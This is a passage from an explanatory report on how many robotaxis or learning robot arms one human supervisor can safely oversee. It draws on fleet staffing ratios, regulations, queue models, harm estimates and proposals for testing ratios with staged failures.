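Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its letter to the senator, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The speed limit matters because the operator sees the road slightly late: with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres before the operator sees a change. One person can drive only one car at a time, so the ratio during remote driving is 1:1, however many cars that person otherwise looks after.

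Continuous watching is the role closest to that of a floor operator among robot arms. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences' *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范编制说明* (2025), notes to a draft standard for the remote safety officers of driverless taxis, describes officers who monitor the vehicles and their surroundings during normal operation. If something goes wrong, they report it and, depending on its severity, take control or pull the car over.

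Critics say that companies draw the line between advising and driving too sharply. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. In one incident, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, according to a federal investigation cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). The car could have rejected the advice but didn't. An adviser can therefore cause harm without directly controlling the car, but someone who only answers questions can't prevent harm in situations the car doesn't ask about.

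### Cars per person

Waymo's 1:43 ratio includes every car in the fleet, even those parked or charging. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. If they average 15 mph, which is a guess, about 1,600 are driving at any moment, so the ratio of people to moving cars is closer to 1:23. The 70 people in the ratio also include a response team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 answer ordinary questions.

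| Operator or rule | Role | People : vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Advising | 1:15 to 1:20 |
| Pony.ai, 2025 | Assisting without control | Up to 1:20 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | Advising | 1:43 for the fleet, perhaps 1:23 on the road |
| Chinese trial guidelines, 2023 | Watching and taking over | At most 1:3 |
| Tesla, March 2026 | Driving at up to 10 mph | 1:1 while driving |

*The second Waymo figure is an estimate. The Tesla ratio follows from the task.*

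Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors its ratio in 2025 and expected to reach 1:30 by the end of that year. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports the ratio for Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company.

These ratios, like those in robot learning, leave out much of the workforce. Cruise reportedly had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle when it stopped driverless service in 2023, far more than "one assistant for 15 to 20 cars" suggests. The Chinese draft standard also assumes that safety officers on the ground and customer service staff will help the remote officer when something goes wrong.

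### How often the cars ask

The seven companies all refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help, so the best public figures are old ones from Cruise. Gizmodo quotes Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, as saying that people assisted the cars 2% to 4% of the time. The company added that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles.

At 15 mph, that is one session every 16 to 20 minutes, which isn't rare. The robot in the earlier examples that needed help every 10 minutes needed it only about twice as often. The sessions must have been short, though, since 2% to 4% of that time is roughly 20 to 50 seconds.

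If each car needs attention 2% to 4% of the time, the fan-out is 25 to 50 cars. Cruise assigned 15 to 20 cars to each assistant, which would keep the assistant busy 30% to 80% of the time. The upper end is above 70%, where people's performance tends to drop.

Suppose each car needs 30 seconds of help every 18 minutes on average. In the queue model, one assistant helping 20 cars would be busy 53% of the time, and cars would wait an average of 28 seconds. The wait was the same in the earlier queue of five arms, so on workload alone the two jobs are about equally demanding.

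A 28-second wait matters little for a car that has stopped at the roadside or can keep driving sensibly, but a gripper closing on a bottle can't wait that long.

The frequency and type of requests also change as the software improves. Motional, another of the seven companies, told the senator that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in 2026. These shares don't show how much the total number of interactions fell, but they suggest that a ratio measured with one version of the software can soon be out of date.

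Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time instead of relying on a fixed ratio. It can bring in more staff, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. A robot-learning project could similarly pause an arm whenever its supervisor falls behind.

### When a whole fleet stops

Sharing a pool of assistants works only if most cars don't need help at the same time. On the evening of 31 March 2026, over 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., and officials went to the scene with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars had stopped on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino's *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (2026).

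Suppose all of a person's cars stop at once and each needs five minutes of that person's time. The last car would wait 10 minutes for help if the person supervised three cars, and 95 minutes if they supervised 20. The waits would be longer if remote help failed, and a fault that stops a hundred cars could easily disable it too.

A fleet of learning robots that share one policy has the same weakness. Most staffing calculations use the average number of calls per hour, which does not predict such an evening.

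### Legal limits in China

The one rule with a clear number for driverless taxis is in the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). The number of people depends on how much the vehicle can do alone:

- Taxis with conditional or high automation, which can drive themselves only under certain conditions, need one safety officer on board each vehicle.
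- Fully autonomous taxis may use remote safety officers in designated areas, with the city government's approval and at least one officer for every three vehicles.
- Buses need a driver or safety officer on board, and freight vehicles generally do too.

The guidelines give no calculation or experiment to support the figure of three. They require remote officers to be able to take control in an emergency, which makes a low ratio understandable. But one person cannot drive three cars at once, so the rule relies on emergencies rarely coinciding.

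Pony.ai's 1:20 seems to break this rule. The two figures may count different people, since *PONY AI Inc. Announces Unaudited First Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2025) describes a remote assistant who doesn't need to control the vehicle. Or the guidelines may have less force than their wording suggests. They were issued as a trial version, and their translators at Georgetown University had found no final version by October 2025.

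After the Wuhan failure, the authorities limited the number of cars instead. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that by late April 2026 China had suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding vehicles to their fleets. The pause was still in place a month later, but Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reports that the leading companies were keeping to their expansion targets. In August, China announced a mandatory national safety standard for autonomous driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

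### Legal limits elsewhere

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office, and companies decide for themselves how many vehicles each person assists. In March 2026, Markey said he was working on legislation to restrict the use of remote operators. California updated its driverless-vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the changes the most significant since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018.

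Other countries define the supervisor's duties but not how many vehicles one person may supervise. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for journeys with nobody in charge on board, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

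Japan's rules were stricter at first. In its guideline for driverless services in limited areas, *限定地域での無人自動運転移動サービスにおいて旅客自動車運送事業者が安全性・利便性を確保するためのガイドライン*, the transport ministry (MLIT) required the same level of safety as with a driver on board and expected remote staff to accept a driver's legal duties. One person following this literally can't supervise many vehicles. Since April 2023, Japanese law has also allowed driverless services under a permit, with a designated supervisor.

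The American rules for small drones, known as Part 107, bar anyone from flying more than one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Operators of drone light shows get such waivers, and a single pilot may launch hundreds of drones. The pilot cannot save a drone that falls, so the organisers keep the audience out of the area below.

Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025 for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, would limit a delivery company to 100 active drones under the simpler of two kinds of approval. This limit applies to the company's whole fleet, not to the number of drones one person can supervise.

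### What carries over to learning robots

Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. This is strong evidence that a fleet can be safe with one remote assistant for dozens of cars. But the software does the emergency braking, so the record doesn't show that a person can watch dozens of machines and stop one in time. A robot-learning project that cites such ratios would need software that prevents harm about as reliably, and a detector that predicts failed tasks doesn't do that.

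The cars also run software that engineers have tested before release. Waymo checks with every new version that its cars still refuse unsafe suggestions. The Chinese guidelines require companies to retrain safety officers promptly after any change to the driving functions. Wang and colleagues' 16 robots could load a new policy between rollouts, which is too often to retrain the supervisors each time. Such a project would have to test updates automatically or release them less often, and either would slow the learning.

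Driverless cars are also generally better at detecting when they may need help and requesting it, whereas a robot arm with a half-trained policy may carry on with the wrong bottle. The arm also needs more help when it does stop. Each arm in the invented hour took 20% of a person's time, five to ten times as much as a Cruise car.

The ability to stop safely is the most useful feature to copy from these vehicles into learning robots, but even driverless cars don't always stop safely. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet while automatically pulling over after a collision. Delivery robots are light and move at walking pace, but they can still create a hazard by stopping in the wrong place. In 2019, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh reported being stranded in the road because a stationary delivery robot was blocking the kerb ramp.

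None of these rules sets a ratio for robots that are learning. The Chinese guidelines come closest, because they allow 1:3 only for vehicles that need no driver under any conditions and require 1:1 for less capable ones. By that logic, a robot arm that regularly needs a person to take over would need its own supervisor, and the ratios in *AutoRT* and *HELP* would be too high.

That is probably too strict for a small arm bolted to a table behind a barrier, which can't run anyone over. It is a reasonable starting point for a mobile robot in an office, where people walk past and the robot may be running a policy installed that morning. The guidelines also tie the ratio to what the machine has been shown to do, but a learning project often has to choose its ratio before anyone knows what its robots can do.

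Working hours are easier to apply to learning robots. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its remote staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and keeps their phones out of reach. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. Someone who only answers requests might manage a 12-hour shift, but someone watching several moving arms for a rare mistake probably couldn't, given how soon Mackworth's volunteers began to miss signals.

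## Choosing a ratio when more data means slower intervention

A supervisor with more robots collects more data per working hour but takes longer to reach a robot in trouble. In the queue of robots that run for 10 minutes and need 1 minute of help, five robots call for help 26 times an hour, and about 9 of those calls come while the supervisor is busy with another robot. Ten robots call 47 times an hour, and about 34 of those calls have to wait. Doubling the robots gives 1.8 times the running time but 3.7 times as many calls that have to wait.

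### From late responses to expected harm

Most unanswered calls cost only time. A rough estimate of the harm multiplies three numbers:

Expected harm per hour = calls per hour × share of calls that are dangerous × chance that the response comes after the time to harm

The robot-learning projects don't report what share of calls is dangerous, so this example assumes one in 1,000. If the danger is a gripper bursting a bottle, a supervisor of five robots is too late 34% of the time. At 26 calls an hour, that gives 26 × 0.001 × 0.34 = 0.009 burst bottles an hour, or one every 112 working hours. With ten robots, the supervisor is too late 71% of the time and a bottle bursts every 30 working hours.

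| Hazard | Time to harm | Five robots | Ten robots | Increase in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits glass | 0.4 s | 38 h | 21 h | 1.8 times |
| Gripper bursts bottle | 8 s | 112 h | 30 h | 3.8 times |
| Robot enters walkway | 30 s | 147 h | 34 h | 4.4 times |
| Spill reaches a power strip | 5 min | 4,900 h | 250 h | 20 times |

*Working hours between accidents, if one call in 1,000 is dangerous and the supervisor clears any waiting work before responding.*

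Nobody can save the glass at any ratio, so the number of broken glasses rises only in proportion to the data. But a supervisor with five robots almost always gets to a spill in time, while one with ten is late for about one spill in twelve. Adding robots therefore causes the largest relative increase in the harm that a person is best at preventing.

The share of one in 1,000 is a guess, but changing it would not change the last column. The assumption that the supervisor clears the queue first matters more. If the robot could recognise danger and make a different-sounding call, the supervisor could prevent the last three accidents at either ratio by answering that call immediately.

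The same figures can be used to estimate what the extra data costs. With five robots, one bottle bursts for every 490 hours of running time. Going from five robots to ten adds one burst bottle for every 141 extra hours. If each burst bottle cost $100 to replace and clean up, that would add about 70 cents to the cost of each extra hour of data, which most projects would pay. This calculation doesn't make sense if the gripper could injure someone, for example by closing on a finger.

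### Learning from corrections and from successes

The value of an extra hour of running time depends on what the policy learns from it. The 96-robot project, published in October 2026, tested this with Collective Experience Learning, a method in which robots pool their recordings to improve a shared policy. Before using it, the team trained the policies on human corrections, with operators watching the robots and taking over when needed. The policies then learned from the robots' own successful rollouts, while people only labelled, reset and monitored safety.

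| Robots collecting | Corrections: stool assembly | Corrections: phone packaging | Own successes: phone packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | |
| 4 | 80.0% | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| 8 | 80.0% | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| 16 | 63.3% | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| 32 | | | 92.5% |
| 64 | | | 95.0% |
| 96 | | | 98.3% |

*Success rates in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each from 120 attempts on two robots that had contributed no training data.*

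Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets had more data. But learning from corrections levelled off on phone packaging and got worse on stool assembly between 8 and 16 robots. The team suggests limited human capacity to monitor and intervene as a possible cause, along with changes in the data. The first explanation is plausible because operators with a queue of robots would miss some failures and reach others too late to record a useful recovery. But the team doesn't report how many operators worked at each fleet size. If it added operators along with the robots, the cause must be something else.

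One possible explanation is that operators differ in skill. When six operators packed phones by remote control, their success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. A larger fleet may draw corrections from more people, including less skilled ones, so the policy may learn a mixture of habits.

Learning from the robots' own successes raised a policy's success rate at packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots. The gains shrank as the fleet grew, and the measured improvement from 64 to 96 robots was only four fewer failures in 120 attempts. With small fleets, the method made the policy worse than it was at the start. A team that first tested the method on four robots would probably conclude that it wasn't worth expanding.

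Even without corrections, people had plenty to do. The fleet completed 24 rollouts a minute outside the lunch break. Using the times from the invented hour, 5 seconds to label each rollout and 30 seconds to reset the scene, that is enough work to keep 14 people constantly busy. Keeping their utilisation at or below 70% would take 20 people, or roughly one for every five robots. Unpacking a phone, a case, a manual, a cable and a charger probably takes longer than 30 seconds, so the real ratio of robots to people may have been lower.

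Something in the fleet broke down every 22 minutes on average, usually a computer or a network connection. But there were 30 incidents in about 660 robot-hours, so a person with five robots would face one roughly every four and a half hours. Software restarted the affected robot's control program while the others carried on, and faults took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time. Yet about a third of the robots were idle at any moment, probably mostly because of resets, labelling and waiting for a person. This suggests that human time limited the fleet more than unreliable hardware did.

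### The work behind autonomous collection

Two years earlier, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) asked in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* whether letting robots practise alone saves any human effort. They took policies trained on a few demonstrations, let them collect more data, and retrained them on the successful rollouts. The study covered seven simulated and real tasks, with more than 100 hours of autonomous collection and over 10,000 real-world test attempts.

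The team spent much of its effort finding a task that a robot could practise without help. They wanted the robot to fold laundry, but the starting positions varied too much, so they narrowed the task to folding one sock. A program that classified success from camera images was wrong 10% to 20% of the time, even after they labelled about 700 rollouts by hand to train it. They tried a shorter, stiffer sock and a rougher table, but the robot still produced folds that couldn't be judged from the camera images.

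They moved on to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where success was easy to detect. About once in 100 rollouts, the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, so they tied it to the robot with a string. The mitt also slowly changed shape with handling, and the success rate of an unchanged policy dropped over several hundred rollouts in a day. The rate recovered after the mitt was left alone for a few hours. The team ended up using two rigid objects, a roll of tape and a plastic nut.

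A supervision ratio doesn't count all this work, which somebody has to do before the first autonomous rollout. Mirchandani and colleagues also warn that a reset that fails even 1% of the time requires significant human monitoring. At that rate, ten robots that each finish a rollout every minute would together get stuck six times an hour. The cheap string improved the ratio more than a more attentive supervisor could have.

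The autonomous data also helped less than hoped. With 20 demonstrations, the policy hung the tape 44% of the time. Adding 320 successful autonomous rollouts left the success rate below 50%, while 30 more demonstrations raised it to 80%. But on the nut task, 100 autonomous successes helped slightly more than 50 extra demonstrations (58% against 53%). Across the tasks, autonomous data typically added about 10 percentage points, and extra demonstrations often added more.

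Later results are more favorable to autonomous practice. The 2024 policies learned one task at a time from scratch, while the 96-robot project started from a large pretrained policy and had far more data. In *SOP*, 80 extra hours of demonstrations raised a policy's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, but three hours of practice with human corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%.

In *SOP*, people corrected the robot when it was failing. Mirchandani and colleagues likewise found that demonstrations helped more when they began where the policy had failed than when they began from random positions. People seem to teach the policy most when they focus on its failures, so a project loses valuable corrections if resets keep its supervisors too busy to make them.

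In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator watches every rollout and can take over, while software steers practice towards situations the policy handles badly. The robot and operator together completed 98% of 1,009 rollouts, so nearly all the intended work got done while the robots learned. The exceptions included mistakes the operator couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

### Changing the ratio as the policy changes

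A ratio that suits one version of a policy may not suit the next. Suppose each attempt takes two minutes and a person spends one minute on each failure. A policy that fails 20% of the time needs help every 10 minutes, as in the queue. When Mirchandani and colleagues swapped their roll of tape for a different one, a policy's success rate fell from 80% to 27%. At that rate, each robot would need help every 2.7 minutes, and five robots would wait an average of 105 seconds for help, as long as ten robots would at the 20% failure rate.

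| Policy | Failure rate | Time between failures | Most robots with supervisor under 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object | 73% | 2.7 min | 3 |
| Familiar object | 20% | 10 min | 8 |
| After more training | 5% | 40 min | 29 |

*Calculated from the queue model. The last row's failure rate is invented.*

The last row shows the risk of planning staffing by workload alone. A supervisor could keep 29 robots running, but looking at each for one second would take almost half a minute.

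Real projects show similar swings. If corrections were the only demand on their time, the operator in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* could have served five to seven robots early in training and more than 30 near the end.

Robots' performance can also get worse. The robot maker AGIBOT reports that success rates and speed both dropped when it moved fleets to unfamiliar sites, and recovered after a few hours of further training. It doesn't say how large the drop was, but a supervisor who kept last month's ratio at a new site would have too many robots to supervise until performance recovered. As in the oven mitt example, the failure rate can also rise when neither the policy nor the site has changed.

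Robots that share a policy can also perform differently. During the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their rollouts and two others failed in most of theirs. The ratio of five robots per person is based on an average, so it would be a poor reason to give both failing robots to one person.

A sensible schedule starts with one or two robots per person and adds one or two more at a time while the failure rate falls. After an update, a new task or a move, the supervisor should go back to fewer robots until the new failure rate is clear. Thirty rollouts are usually enough to notice that failures have doubled from 20% to 40%, and five arms doing 15 rollouts an hour each would finish them in 24 minutes.

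This schedule is impossible if the policy changes every few minutes, and frequent updates may not help learning much anyway. With 16 robots packing phones, the 96-robot team got 86.7% success when it sent out a new policy every 500 training steps, 75.0% when it did so every 100 steps and 80.0% when it did so every 1,500. The gap between the 500-step and 1,500-step results is small enough to be chance. Saving updates for a shift change might therefore do little harm to learning, and would let supervisors spend a whole shift with robots that behave consistently.

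Rare dangers take longer to show up. To be 95% confident that a dangerous movement happens less than once in 1,000 rollouts, a team would need about 3,000 rollouts in a row without one, which would take five arms 40 working hours. Most teams will have replaced the policy by then, so they can use the failure rate to guide the workload, but their protection against serious harm has to work for any policy.

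### Raising the ratio safely

Suppose a project wants to go from five robots per person to ten. The queue gives a rough comparison of the options.

| Arrangement | Output, in full-speed robots | Hours between burst bottles | Hours between walkway incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person, 5 robots | 4.4 | 112 | 147 |
| 1 person, 10 robots | 7.9 | 30 | 34 |
| 1 person, 10 robots at half speed | 4.6 | 97 | 155 |
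| 1 person, 10 robots, automatic stop in 90% of dangerous moments | 7.9 | 297 | 338 |
| 2 people, 5 robots each | 8.7 | 56 | 74 |
| 2 people, 10 robots, one person only watching | 7.9 | 53 | Rare |

*The watcher looks at each robot for one second in turn. The other assumptions are those of the harm calculation.*

Slowing the robots down is nearly useless here, because ten robots at half speed collect about as much data as five at full speed and burst bottles about as often. It still makes sense for the few seconds when an arm passes near a person, to give them time to move away.

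Automatic stops help most. To make ten robots as safe per hour as five without them, the software would have to catch about three quarters of the dangerous moments. Nobody has shown that detectors built to recognise failing tasks can do this. The table leaves out false alarms and over-trust.

Splitting the roles, as *HELP* does with its floor operator and teleoperator, works well against slow hazards. A person who only watches ten robots will notice one drifting towards a walkway long before it arrives. Against the bottle, it is no better than two people with five robots each, because the watcher is looking elsewhere for most of the 8 seconds. It also produces about 10% less data, since only one person is helping the robots. The watcher's job is dull, so their attention fades, but the two people could swap every half hour or so.

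Fences remove the walkway column but leave the bottles unchanged. Each robot should have its own fence. With a single fence around all ten, the whole fleet would stop whenever the supervisor went in to help one robot, which at this workload would be most of the hour.

When a robot can pause safely, as the arms used by Qiao and colleagues can, the only loss from a late supervisor is waiting time. Safe pausing does not help when a robot carries on with the wrong bottle.

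Cheap physical changes should come first, because they keep working after a policy update. These include individual barriers, strings on objects that tend to fall, and removing anything dangerous that the task doesn't need. Safe pausing comes next, then automatic stops for dangers a sensor can recognise. The number of robots one person watches should depend on the remaining hazards, since only those rely on the supervisor's attention.

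### Testing a ratio with staged failures

A team could test a ratio with its own robots in five steps:

1. List the hazards in the room and measure each time to harm, for example by filming the gripper as it crushes an empty bottle.
2. Program a robot to start one of these movements at a random moment, using a harmless stand-in such as a foam hand, or a strip of tape on the floor in place of the walkway.
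3. Record the time from the first visible sign until the robot has stopped moving, which is later than when the person presses the button.
4. Repeat this with one, two, four and eight robots per person, spread over whole shifts.
5. Count the share of responses that took longer than the time to harm, because an average would hide the slow ones.

Staged failures should be rare. The nine men who stopped an overrunning arm so quickly in the 1987 experiment knew it would overrun several times in every series of movements. One staged failure every half hour would be closer to real supervision, although still far too frequent. At that rate, thirty failures would take 15 hours at each ratio. Even if the supervisor stopped all thirty in time, the true rate of late responses could be as high as 10%. Getting that limit down to 1% would take 300 staged failures and 150 hours. The test can therefore rule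 out a bad ratio fairly quickly, but it can't prove that a good one is very safe.

The hazards should also appear in rollouts that are otherwise going well. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when a robot stops making progress, so a test made up of stuck robots would overstate how well the supervisor catches hazards. Their university's review board approved their study even though the arm was simulated, so a university team that stages hazards with real arms should expect to need approval too.

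The test should use the people who will do the job. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants with different levels of experience took over from a robot that was exploring an area. After experts and people with moderate experience stepped in, the robot covered more ground than it would have alone. Novices made no significant difference, and some of their interventions reduced the area covered. In one scenario, the robot did better without human help. An engineer who has spent a year with an arm may manage six, but that is little evidence of how many a new operator can manage in their first week.

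Between tests, ordinary records can show when supervisors are reacting more slowly at the current ratio. The 96-robot team logged the start and end of 9,834 rollouts and the timing of every fault. With little extra effort, a team could also log the time and reason for each manual stop, then check the video to see how long the robot had been in trouble before anyone reacted.

### When only objects are at risk

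A project can weigh the cost of broken objects against the value of the data, as with the 70 cents an hour for burst bottles. Even losing a cheap arm now and then might cost less than hiring another supervisor. A crushed hand can't be priced in the same way, so treating both risks alike would either expose people to too much danger or waste hours of work on protecting cups. By this argument, one person could reasonably supervise ten or more arms that can only damage objects, but should supervise far fewer robots that work among people.

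Safety near people could even improve, because fewer supervisors in the room means fewer people a robot could hit. A project that saves labour by letting cups break also has more labour for the robots that work near passers-by.

The main objection is that risk to objects usually brings risk to people. The supervisor has to clean up the liquid from a burst bottle or the shards of a broken glass. In the ten-robot queue, the supervisor goes to a robot 47 times an hour, often to put something back by hand. Adding robots per person doesn't reduce the number of resets per rollout, so the supervisor has to reach in just as often for each one, and now does it in a hurry. Some objects are also dangerous themselves, such as the hot water that Wang and colleagues used to make tea.

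Supervisors may also carry habits from one setting to another. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes a written procedure in which operators complete the first three to five attempts themselves. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, they let it explore until time runs out, and they take over from the start only after five failures in a row. They hold back because the robot often learns more this way than from frequent guidance, and safety limits on the robot make this acceptable. But someone who spends months practising not to intervene may hesitate when supervising a robot without those limits.

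A higher ratio is justified if a barrier with an automatic stop guarantees that nobody can reach an arm while it can move. The ratio can then depend on the price of breakages and the supervisor's workload, and eight robots per person would be reasonable for a policy that needs help every ten minutes. If people reach in between moving arms, or the robot drives around among them, the ratio has to account for the risk of injury, even when the robot carries only soft objects such as sponges. Barriers can also quickly stop protecting people if somebody props a gate open to speed up resets.
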